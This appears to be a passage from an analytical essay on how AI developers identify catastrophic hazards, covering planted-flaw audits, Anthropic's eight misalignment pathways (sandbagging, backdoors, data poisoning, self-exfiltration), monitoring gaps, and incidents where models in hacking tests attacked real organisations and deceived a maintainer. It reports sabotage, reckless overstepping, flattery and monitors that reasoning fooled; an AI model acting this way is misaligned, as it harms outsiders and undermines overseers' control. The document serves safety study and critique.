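*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of planted flaws. The researchers trained 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 odd or worrying habits, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or getting much more peppy as a conversation went on. Each habit appeared in four versions, which differed in how the researchers had instilled it and how they had trained the model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeded if any was right.

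With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success also varied widely with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. Nobody knows which group real flaws resemble, so a developer cannot use any of these figures as the coverage of its own audits.

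Because the investigator gets ten guesses, this mostly tests whether it can think of the right habit. It could have included a habit it doubted among the ten, so most misses were probably failures to think of it. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation, and the investigator found this in just 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It was able to confirm the habit but had no reason to ask about AI policy until a tool that reads the model's internal activity showed traces of AI governance and regulation. With that hint, it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs.

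Evidence did not always lead investigators to the right hypothesis. When the planted habit was faking solutions to impossible programming problems, the same tool pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They also had summaries that explicitly described the increasingly peppy model's rising enthusiasm, but they mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

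Giving investigators a list of suspicions could even narrow their search. In one arrangement, the investigator could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated red-teaming program. Petri had worked through 106 standard starting instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of those who read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, investigators found one habit, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they found another, a concern for animal welfare, in only 37 runs, compared with 60, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. AI-drafted hazard tables may have the same effect on safety engineers, and this experiment is more direct evidence of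 that than the invented inputs in Siddique's formula.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, who knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, had two hours to identify them with the help of an automated agent. The auditor classified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs.

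The agent on its own would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had held about 2,100 conversations, and its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. For two of the saboteurs, though, the agent left this evidence out when it combined its notes into an overall report, probably because all five models misbehaved in minor ways, which made the serious cases harder to pick out. The human auditor found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. A board that had seen only the agent's report might have approved two saboteurs. That would have been an evaluation failure, because sabotage was on the list and the files contained evidence of it.

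Which error is more common in these games therefore depends largely on the instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues did not tell their investigator what to look for, and it mostly failed to think of the flaw. Treutlein and colleagues named the hazard, so their agent could fail only at recognising it. Real audits involve both thinking of hazards and recognising them, and none of these experiments shows how often each goes wrong in practice.

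Researchers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones an audit missed, much as biologists use tagged animals to estimate a population. If an audit finds 7 of 10 planted flaws and 14 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then the 14 are about 70% of the natural flaws, and about 6 are still hidden. But planted flaws may well be easier to find, because researchers create them through narrow training that leaves clear traces inside the model. The saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues were also not trained to avoid detection, and a model that recognised an audit might behave well until it was over. Above all, somebody had to think of every planted flaw, so these games cannot measure how well investigators find flaws that nobody has imagined.

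### A machine against a bug bounty

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on its classifiers, the programs that try to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then gave an automated red-teaming system the same task, with the same 8 questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic's goal was for the system's findings to be more substantial overall than those from the bounties, and it judged that they were.

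This was targeted red-teaming on both sides. Everybody already knew that people might get past the classifiers, and the contest measured how badly the classifiers could fail on questions chosen in advance. A strong automated attacker is very useful for this. If it reliably breaks weak classifiers and seldom breaks sound ones, its failure to break a future classifier will be good evidence, by Kaur's standard, that the classifier is sound. Anthropic can also repeat the test after every change.

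Anthropic's announcement compares the strength of the findings but does not state how many different weaknesses each side found or how many both found. Those counts would be much more useful for estimating coverage, because the system could have won 23 of the 24 contests whether few or many weaknesses remained unfound. If the humans had found 10 kinds of weakness and the system 20, with 8 in common, the estimated total would be 25, with only about 3 still unfound. With 2 in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 72 still unfound.

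According to the same set of updates, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching. It stopped running the check routinely, and a later repeat also flagged nothing. There may be little left to find, or the check and the existing reviews may miss the same problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting in the data a few bad examples of a kind that its existing reviews are known to miss, then running the check again.

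## How frontier risk reports argue that their list is long enough

Audits with planted flaws cannot show that a developer's hazard list is complete, so a developer who wants to rely on the list has to argue that nothing important is missing. Anthropic has tried to make this argument in a series of risk reports, and by August 2026 it had stated the argument as a numbered claim that outsiders can examine.

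### Nine pathways, then eight

The series began with a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a misaligned model takes actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) judged this risk very low for Claude Opus 4, because it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. These two general reasons reassured Anthropic about most of the pathways to catastrophe it had in mind, but it did not find them "sufficient on their own", so it also examined nine pathways separately.

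METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, notes in its review of the pilot that Anthropic meant the conclusion to also cover some future models. A developer that reuses its list of hazards this way has to include the hazards of models that do not exist yet.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had eight pathways, followed by about a page headed "Other pathways". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept the same eight with slightly different names. In each of them, a model does one of the following:

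1. puts less than full effort into safety research across many tasks, which researchers call sandbagging;
2. undermines particular pieces of safety research;
3. hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models;
4. poisons the training data of future models;
5. copies itself out of the company and operates on its own;
6. keeps running inside the company without supervision;
7. undermines research at other large AI developers;
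8. undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic changed the scope more than the list. In February it defined sabotage to include harm that a model did "inadvertently", and named innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause. The August definition leaves this out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, that it explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks this is too narrow, because an AI pursuing its own goals could do enormous harm incidentally.

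Anthropic had named innocent mistakes in February, so leaving them out is an exclusion by scope. If that choice proved wrong, it would be an evaluation failure.

Safety engineers face this choice at the start of any assessment, when they decide which parts of the world count as the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that if the boundary is too small, nobody addresses some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineers become responsible for risks they cannot control. Anthropic's last two pathways are close to the outer limit because the harm would occur in other organisations. Anthropic therefore makes a weaker claim about use outside the company, calling catastrophic harm there only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

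### How the August report divides the risk

In August Anthropic analysed two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that it calls Model 2. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from their misalignment after safeguards have done their work, and divided it into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk.

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but causes harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately put into the model.

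Uncovered risk plays the same role as *u* in the bug-fixing example, so Anthropic has at least not left that term out.

Anthropic argues in Claim 8 that engineered risk is low because it would be hard to insert a capable backdoor without anyone noticing, and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that somebody might insert a flaw for a modest purpose and get a much worse result than they intended. They disagree about how to judge a hazard that both have already thought of.

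Anthropic further divides covered risk into three parts, based on whether it already has reason to think the misalignment exists and how widely the misalignment appears. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it would probably show up in training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each part, Anthropic multiplies three quantities, using ratings in words: the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

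| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

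Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, supports many of these ratings. If the claim is wrong, a lack of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

Anthropic concludes from these claims that covered risk is very low, but raises the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. It also rates uncovered risk and engineered risk as low. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means 1 unit of expected harm and "low" means 10. Before the adjustment for uncertainty, the total is 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 units, 20 of which come from outside the eight pathways. After the adjustment, the total is 30 units, and two thirds still come from outside those pathways.

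Mowshowitz doubts that ratings such as "low" and "very low" have strict definitions, and Anthropic may not have meant them to be added up. He also points out that the total risk can't be lower than "low", because engineered risk alone is rated "low". Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for misalignment as a whole. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic uses "low" in two senses.

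### Unknown misalignment is a different gap

Claims 3 and 4 address "unknown severe misalignment", but Anthropic's definition of "severe" limits which surprises they cover. As Mowshowitz paraphrases the definition, misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. "Unknown severe misalignment" therefore means an undetected flaw that could do harm in a way already listed.

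A model might do careless work on safety research whenever it believes nobody is checking. Even if Anthropic hasn't noticed this misalignment, its pathway is the first of the eight on the list. Anthropic might also know that a model is overeager to finish its tasks, but not list the pathway by which this eagerness leads to a catastrophe.

The remedies also differ. Better tests would help to find the careless researcher, because people already know what harm to look for. They would be much less likely to reveal the overeager model's missing route to harm, since testers could watch its eagerness for months without realising what harm it might cause.

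Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns undetected misalignment. Anthropic spends about twelve pages on Claim 3, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour. It spends about two pages on Claim 7, which concerns missing pathways. Anthropic also groups the limitations of its analysis under four headings, none of which is about missing pathways: covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, models' awareness that they are being tested, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find or more harmful than expected.

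METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about detection in the spring. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that other similar behaviour remained undetected. This is a good reason to distrust Claims 3 and 4, but it has little bearing on whether a list of eight pathways is long enough.

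### Claim 7, premise by premise

The title of Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of.
2. For each of the eight, there is a strong case that it is unlikely, or that Anthropic would detect it and stop it in time.
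3. Any pathway that is not on the list either carries little risk or resembles the listed ones closely enough for the same safeguards to work.
4. Uncovered risk is therefore low.

The first premise describes a search, so its value depends on how likely that search was to find a missing pathway. The list did not change between February and August, although Anthropic's models became much more capable in those months. We would expect this if the list was already complete, but also if nobody had seriously tried to extend it. Anthropic could publish the candidates it rejected, with reasons, so that readers could see how far the search had gone and check whether Anthropic had already dismissed a pathway they thought of.

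Anthropic can fairly say that the pathways are broad. "Undermining safety-relevant R&D" covers thousands of possible acts, and a competent engineer given that heading could think of tests and safeguards for many of them. This breadth also makes the second premise harder to defend. A specific barrier can support a strong case against one act, such as copying a model's files to an outside server, but a strong case against every way of undermining research has to cover acts that nobody has described.

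Mowshowitz sees this problem in how Anthropic argues about individual hazards. In his summary, Anthropic tends to pick the clearest form of a danger, show that this form is unlikely, and conclude that the danger as a whole is probably unlikely too. That works only if the less clear forms are also unlikely. He adds that Anthropic refers back to Claim 7 when arguing that it would catch irreversible threats such as a model's escape. If his reading is correct, a mistake in Claim 7 would also weaken the case for covered risk.

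Mowshowitz's main objection is to the third premise, and he borrows it from machine learning. Researchers set aside some examples, the "held-out test set", and use them only to check the finished model. Good results on the training examples prove little, because the researchers have adjusted the model until it does well on them. Anthropic built its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind. According to Mowshowitz, success against those pathways would be evidence about an unexpected one only if Anthropic had not planned specifically for those eight.

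Suppose the safeguards would stop either 90% or 50% of all the pathways that exist, and Anthropic wants to know which. If eight pathways were a random sample that nobody had prepared for, the safeguards would stop all eight with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%, in the first case and 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, in the second. Eight successes would then favour the 90% figure by about 110 to 1. But if engineers kept working until the safeguards could handle those eight, success was nearly certain in both cases and doesn't help to tell them apart.

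Anthropic could run something closer to a held-out test. It would freeze its safeguards, ask people who have not seen the list to write their own pathways to catastrophe, discard any that match the original eight, and check whether the frozen safeguards would stop the rest. The number of new pathways would test the first premise, and the share that the safeguards stopped would test the third. But the sample would probably be small. If the outsiders found three new pathways and the safeguards stopped all three, a failure rate of 50% would still be quite plausible, because safeguards with that rate would stop all three one time in eight.

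Mowshowitz calls the list useful and necessary, and he agrees that a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely. But he objects to treating ruling out these eight pathways as ruling out everything else.

### The best reply to the critics

Anthropic's strongest defence is that much of its evidence does not depend on the list. A model that cannot plan secretly, or that has no dangerous goals, would have trouble with almost any complicated plot, including one nobody has thought of. The third premise then requires only that unlisted pathways modestly resemble listed ones, in that both depend on a model doing something harmful over many steps without anyone noticing.

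Anthropic's monitoring is also fairly general. AI models read records of what other models do inside the company and look for five things: serious violations of a user's intent or deception about them, attempts to weaken security or safety, deliberate sabotage of a task, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Only the last depends on the list, so a monitor looking for deception might well interrupt a pathway that isn't on it.

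METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about all pathways, including unlisted ones, but it is weaker evidence about slow ones, because poisoned training data or a hidden backdoor might have no visible effect until a later model arrives.

This reply probably justifies a lower estimate of uncovered risk than the list alone would. However, Anthropic decided in the pilot that general arguments were not sufficient, and added a separate discussion of each salient pathway. An unlisted pathway is covered only by the general arguments, which Anthropic had found insufficient for the listed ones. To be as confident about unlisted pathways as about listed ones, Anthropic would need stronger general arguments than it had in 2025, or a reason to think that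 unlisted pathways are less dangerous.

The general arguments also depend on a monitor recognising unfamiliar trouble. Mowshowitz questions this, citing the roughly 141,000 test runs in which Claude had unintended internet access, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. He would like monitors to have one more category, for anything they cannot explain. A human could then read those records, which would make the catch-all something people can act on.

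A category for the unexplained would bring in many harmless oddities, so it would probably need more readers. Anthropic's staff read only about 50 flagged records a week, after a second round of automated filtering. That filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

Random sampling is another safeguard that requires no theory of what might go wrong. Besides its main monitoring, Anthropic samples about 0.02% of all internal traffic, though not consistently. If an unlisted pathway left traces in 1,000 separate records, consistent random sampling at that rate would have an 18% chance of including at least one. With 10,000 such records, the chance would be 86%. Someone would still have to recognize that the record mattered, but the selection of records would not depend on the eight listed pathways.

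### What outside reviewers look for

Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is a more formal way to look for gaps in an assurance case. The writers collect reasons to doubt each claim and then try to eliminate them. They can express their confidence as a pair of numbers, such as 7 doubts eliminated out of 8 identified. If Anthropic applied this method to its pathways, its position would be that it has dealt with 8 out of 8. If a critic thought of a ninth, the score would fall to 8 out of 9. The second number includes only the doubts that somebody has raised, so writers who search less thoroughly will reach a perfect score sooner.

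Anthropic has sought criticism from several sources. It included Claude's review of the August risk assessment, in which Claude raised concerns about whether training had shaped the models to do well on the alignment assessment. A METR staff member also tested the monitoring system by attacking it and found several new weaknesses, though Anthropic said none were "as severe as the ones we were already aware of".

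*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the August analysis itself. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review was reasonably independent in this instance, but working only from the report limited what it could discover. Reviewers can find weak reasoning by reading a document, but to find a pathway that the document leaves out, they would have to rely on what they already know or examine the company's systems themselves.

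METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research too much. METR received a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which automation doubles the pace of progress. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

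The extra access made that disagreement possible, since nobody could have estimated the speed-up from the published report. But the disagreement, like METR's earlier one about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, is about the size of a danger already on Anthropic's list. This is to be expected when reviewers work through a developer's document section by section. Claim 7 would be better tested if reviewers with the same access drew up their own list of dangers from scratch.

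Short updates between full reports make it easier to keep overlooking a missing pathway. Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 describes alignment risk in terms of what changed since the previous assessment, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk remains low. Such an update saves work when little has changed, but it doesn't require anyone to re-examine the list of pathways.

Updates can also appear to cover more than they do. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April and corrected it three days later. Some passages had seemed to discuss alignment risk in general, so Anthropic reworded them to make clear that they concerned failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, and "not all future alignment risks".

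### What regulators and other developers require

Claim 7 is about pathways for misalignment and is not an argument for the August report's choice of three threat models, which are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among them. Anthropic said in February that it was concentrating on a small number of especially important catastrophic risks and would meet any wider legal requirements in separate documents.

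The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets wider requirements that developers can follow to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also use a structured process to find other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on what they know about their own model and similar ones. They must write scenarios for each serious risk and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their model tests.

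A regulator can enforce duties like these because they concern what the developer does. It can ask for the list of candidates, the scenarios and the records of open-ended tests, although it cannot check directly that nothing is missing. The fixed list of four at least prevents a developer from leaving out a well-known danger because it is inconvenient.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised a continuing process to identify new categories of catastrophic risk. In the 2025 revision, it set five conditions that a category must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be plausible, severe, measurable, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI also keeps a second group of "research categories", such as sandbagging, that do not yet meet the conditions, so it doesn't have to discard a hazard that is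 only partly understood. But nobody usually knows how to measure newly imagined hazards, so they will tend to start in this second group, where OpenAI's commitments are weaker.

Google DeepMind starts its Frontier Safety Framework from broad risk domains. For each one, it works out how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capability the model would need to do so. The first version, in 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Revisions in 2025 added deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control, and harmful manipulation. People had discussed both for years before 2024, so DeepMind probably added them more because its priorities had changed than because it had just discovered them.

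In 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. They graded the search for unknown risks separately from the handling of known ones. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies lacked a systematic search for unknown risks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

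These scores measure written commitments. A company could promise an open-ended search and do it badly, or do one well without promising it. Still, a written commitment makes the search harder to drop when a release is late.

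## What frontier assessments have missed and what they have misjudged

A developer's written commitments show what it intends to look for. Identifying what developers have overlooked requires cases in which an assessment or test plan proved wrong and someone published enough detail to classify the mistake. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 nearly meet these conditions, and this section tries to classify them. They involve Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a group of independent researchers.

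### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so the classifiers' own records would have shown no sign of the problem.

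Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report in the tenth month of this gap. The report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August Anthropic wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now puts the February risk at low. (It also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low in August, but for a different reason.)

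In this case, the assessor is the team behind the February report, and the hazard is that a contractor gets help with a weapon from an unfiltered model. A correct view of this hazard would have changed the rating and presumably the filters, so the answer to question 1 of the classification procedure is yes. The report also had a heading that nearly covered this hazard, since Anthropic listed manual vetting of users it exempts from the classifiers among its safeguards.

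That heading was probably too vague to lead to a useful test. An engineer who read it might check how carefully Anthropic vets customers who ask for an exemption. But the contractors had never asked for one. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had screening too weak to stop even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic could have found the gap by comparing the number of conversations with its models to the number its classifiers processed. But hardly anyone would make that comparison unless they already suspected that some traffic bypassed the classifiers. That idea was missing, so this was a generation failure.

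It does not seem to have hurt anybody. Anthropic had a model read every message people sent through the platforms in those months, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

After this surprise, Anthropic sensibly concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A second problem had turned up on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models outside their assigned work. Claim 7 in Anthropic's August report covers only misalignment, so it offers no reassurance about gaps of this sort.

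### Hacking tests that reached real targets

Developers often measure a model's hacking skills with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off the safeguards used in public versions to measure the most the model can do. The exercise is then safe only if the model attacks nothing outside it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had attacked something outside one of its tests, and within a week Anthropic and AISI had discovered that the same had happened in theirs.

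OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody could have listed that flaw in advance, but "a model gets out of its test environment" is specific enough to suggest a second barrier, such as an alarm on outgoing traffic, which would have helped whatever the flaw was. OpenAI had isolated the environment but trusted the isolation too much, so this looks like an evaluation failure.

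The classification depends on OpenAI having isolated the test at least partly for safety. Testers also isolate models to stop them from looking up answers, and if that had been OpenAI's only reason, the isolation would not show that anyone had considered harm to outsiders. It seems unlikely to have been the only reason, because OpenAI's safety framework had covered models acting on their own since 2023.

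Anthropic started checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found six in which a model gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed. Irregular, a partner company, had built the exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Both companies believed this, but they had misunderstood each other, and the models did have internet access.

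None of the eight pathways in the February risk report describes anything this specific. The closest is a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic defined sabotage in the report as a model tampering with the organisation that had given it access, but these models harmed strangers. The report did mention innocent mistakes "in particularly high-stakes situations", which could cover almost anything, but few people would have considered a fictional company on a test network high-stakes. Anthropic admitted in July that such tests "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside them is real.

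So the hazard fell under a heading too broad to lead an engineer to check a test network for an open connection. That leaves question 4, whether Anthropic could have reached the right decision by correcting a judgement it had already made. It could have. One way was to test the written claim of "no internet access", which anyone could have done without imagining an attack. At the company with the bug-fixing agent, by contrast, nobody had written the assumption down.

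Anthropic had also noticed earlier that its models could be reckless. The system card for Mythos 5, published with the model before the July disclosures, reported that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment but changed the company's view of how severe the consequences could be. The case is therefore mixed, since Anthropic missed the specific hazard and misjudged two things related to it.

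Anthropic's first search for affected runs missed a set with internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The February risk report focuses on that model, so Anthropic already had evidence of the hazard in its files when it published the report.

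Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as bad or worse. The four served somewhat like planted flaws, since a scan that caught only half of such incidents would have had a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. But Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the scan would catch incidents that look different.

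Anthropic also misjudged the incidents at first. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and they classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real only three times (in about 1% of its actions). Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The investigators had considered misalignment from the beginning but ruled it out too quickly, partly because they accepted the model's statements about what it believed.

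Anthropic also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the same biased reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. General monitoring is Anthropic's best defence against pathways it has not listed, and this result is a reason to trust some forms of it less than others.

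### A risk that AISI had accepted

UK AISI's case looks similar but has a different cause. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst of these, the agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

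AISI knew that this test had internet access. It had switched the access on partly so that the agents could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", and says that it did not anticipate an agent using the connection against real people.

The first admission describes an evaluation failure and the second a generation failure. The case is an evaluation failure, because "internet access during a hacking test is risky" was evidently specific enough to act on. AISI already used detailed controls on network access in all its other tests, and those controls could have limited what the agent could reach, whether or not anyone had imagined it deceiving a maintainer. The failure was caused by a judgement that had once been reasonable but was out of date.

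AISI also had a recent warning. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic had paused all its hacking tests on 23 July but did not announce this until a week later.

The behaviour was also fairly frequent, occurring in nine of 43 runs (21%). At that rate, a trial of ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one case. This assumes that the runs were independent, which is only roughly true because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Still, a small set of runs was enough for AISI to find this failure, but it had to read the logs and look for the right thing.

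When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulated test, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended scope. Its testers knew that the model could be reckless, but they had not thought of the situation that would show the extent of its recklessness.

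*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why the simpler test of asking the model what it thought of attacking real people would have given misleading answers. The AISI researchers added statements to the summary of the task so far that the agent relies on, then let the model continue in a simulation. When several added statements said that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It continued attacking anyway, including in every sample with 16 such statements. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

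Five of the six other models in that comparison showed the same kind of inconsistency to a lesser extent, and the size of the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which Järviniemi and colleagues suspect behaved better partly because it more often recognised that somebody might be testing its alignment. An assessor can therefore identify the right hazard, test for it, and still badly underestimate it.

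Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time of the incident. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting it and is adding monitors that can stop a test while it runs.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published two explanations by 2 May.

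By OpenAI's account, the update had done well in its standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and released the update, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It later called the release the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and it had already published rules against models flattering users.

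The hazard was therefore known by name and specific enough to test for, and researchers had been publishing tests for sycophancy since 2022. Under the procedure, this is an evaluation failure. OpenAI weighed its testers' warning about how this version behaved against the favourable results and gave the warning too little weight. If OpenAI had simply forgotten the warning, one could call this a generation failure instead.

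OpenAI also misjudged how much sycophancy mattered. It wrote afterwards that it had not fully realized how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Sycophancy is a nuisance to most users when a model praises a bad business plan, but it can be dangerous when the model agrees with somebody in a mental health crisis.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Two months before that update, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had reported what they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The trained model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training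 examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Few people seem to have expected this. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They didn't know which results were real, which helped guard against hindsight bias.

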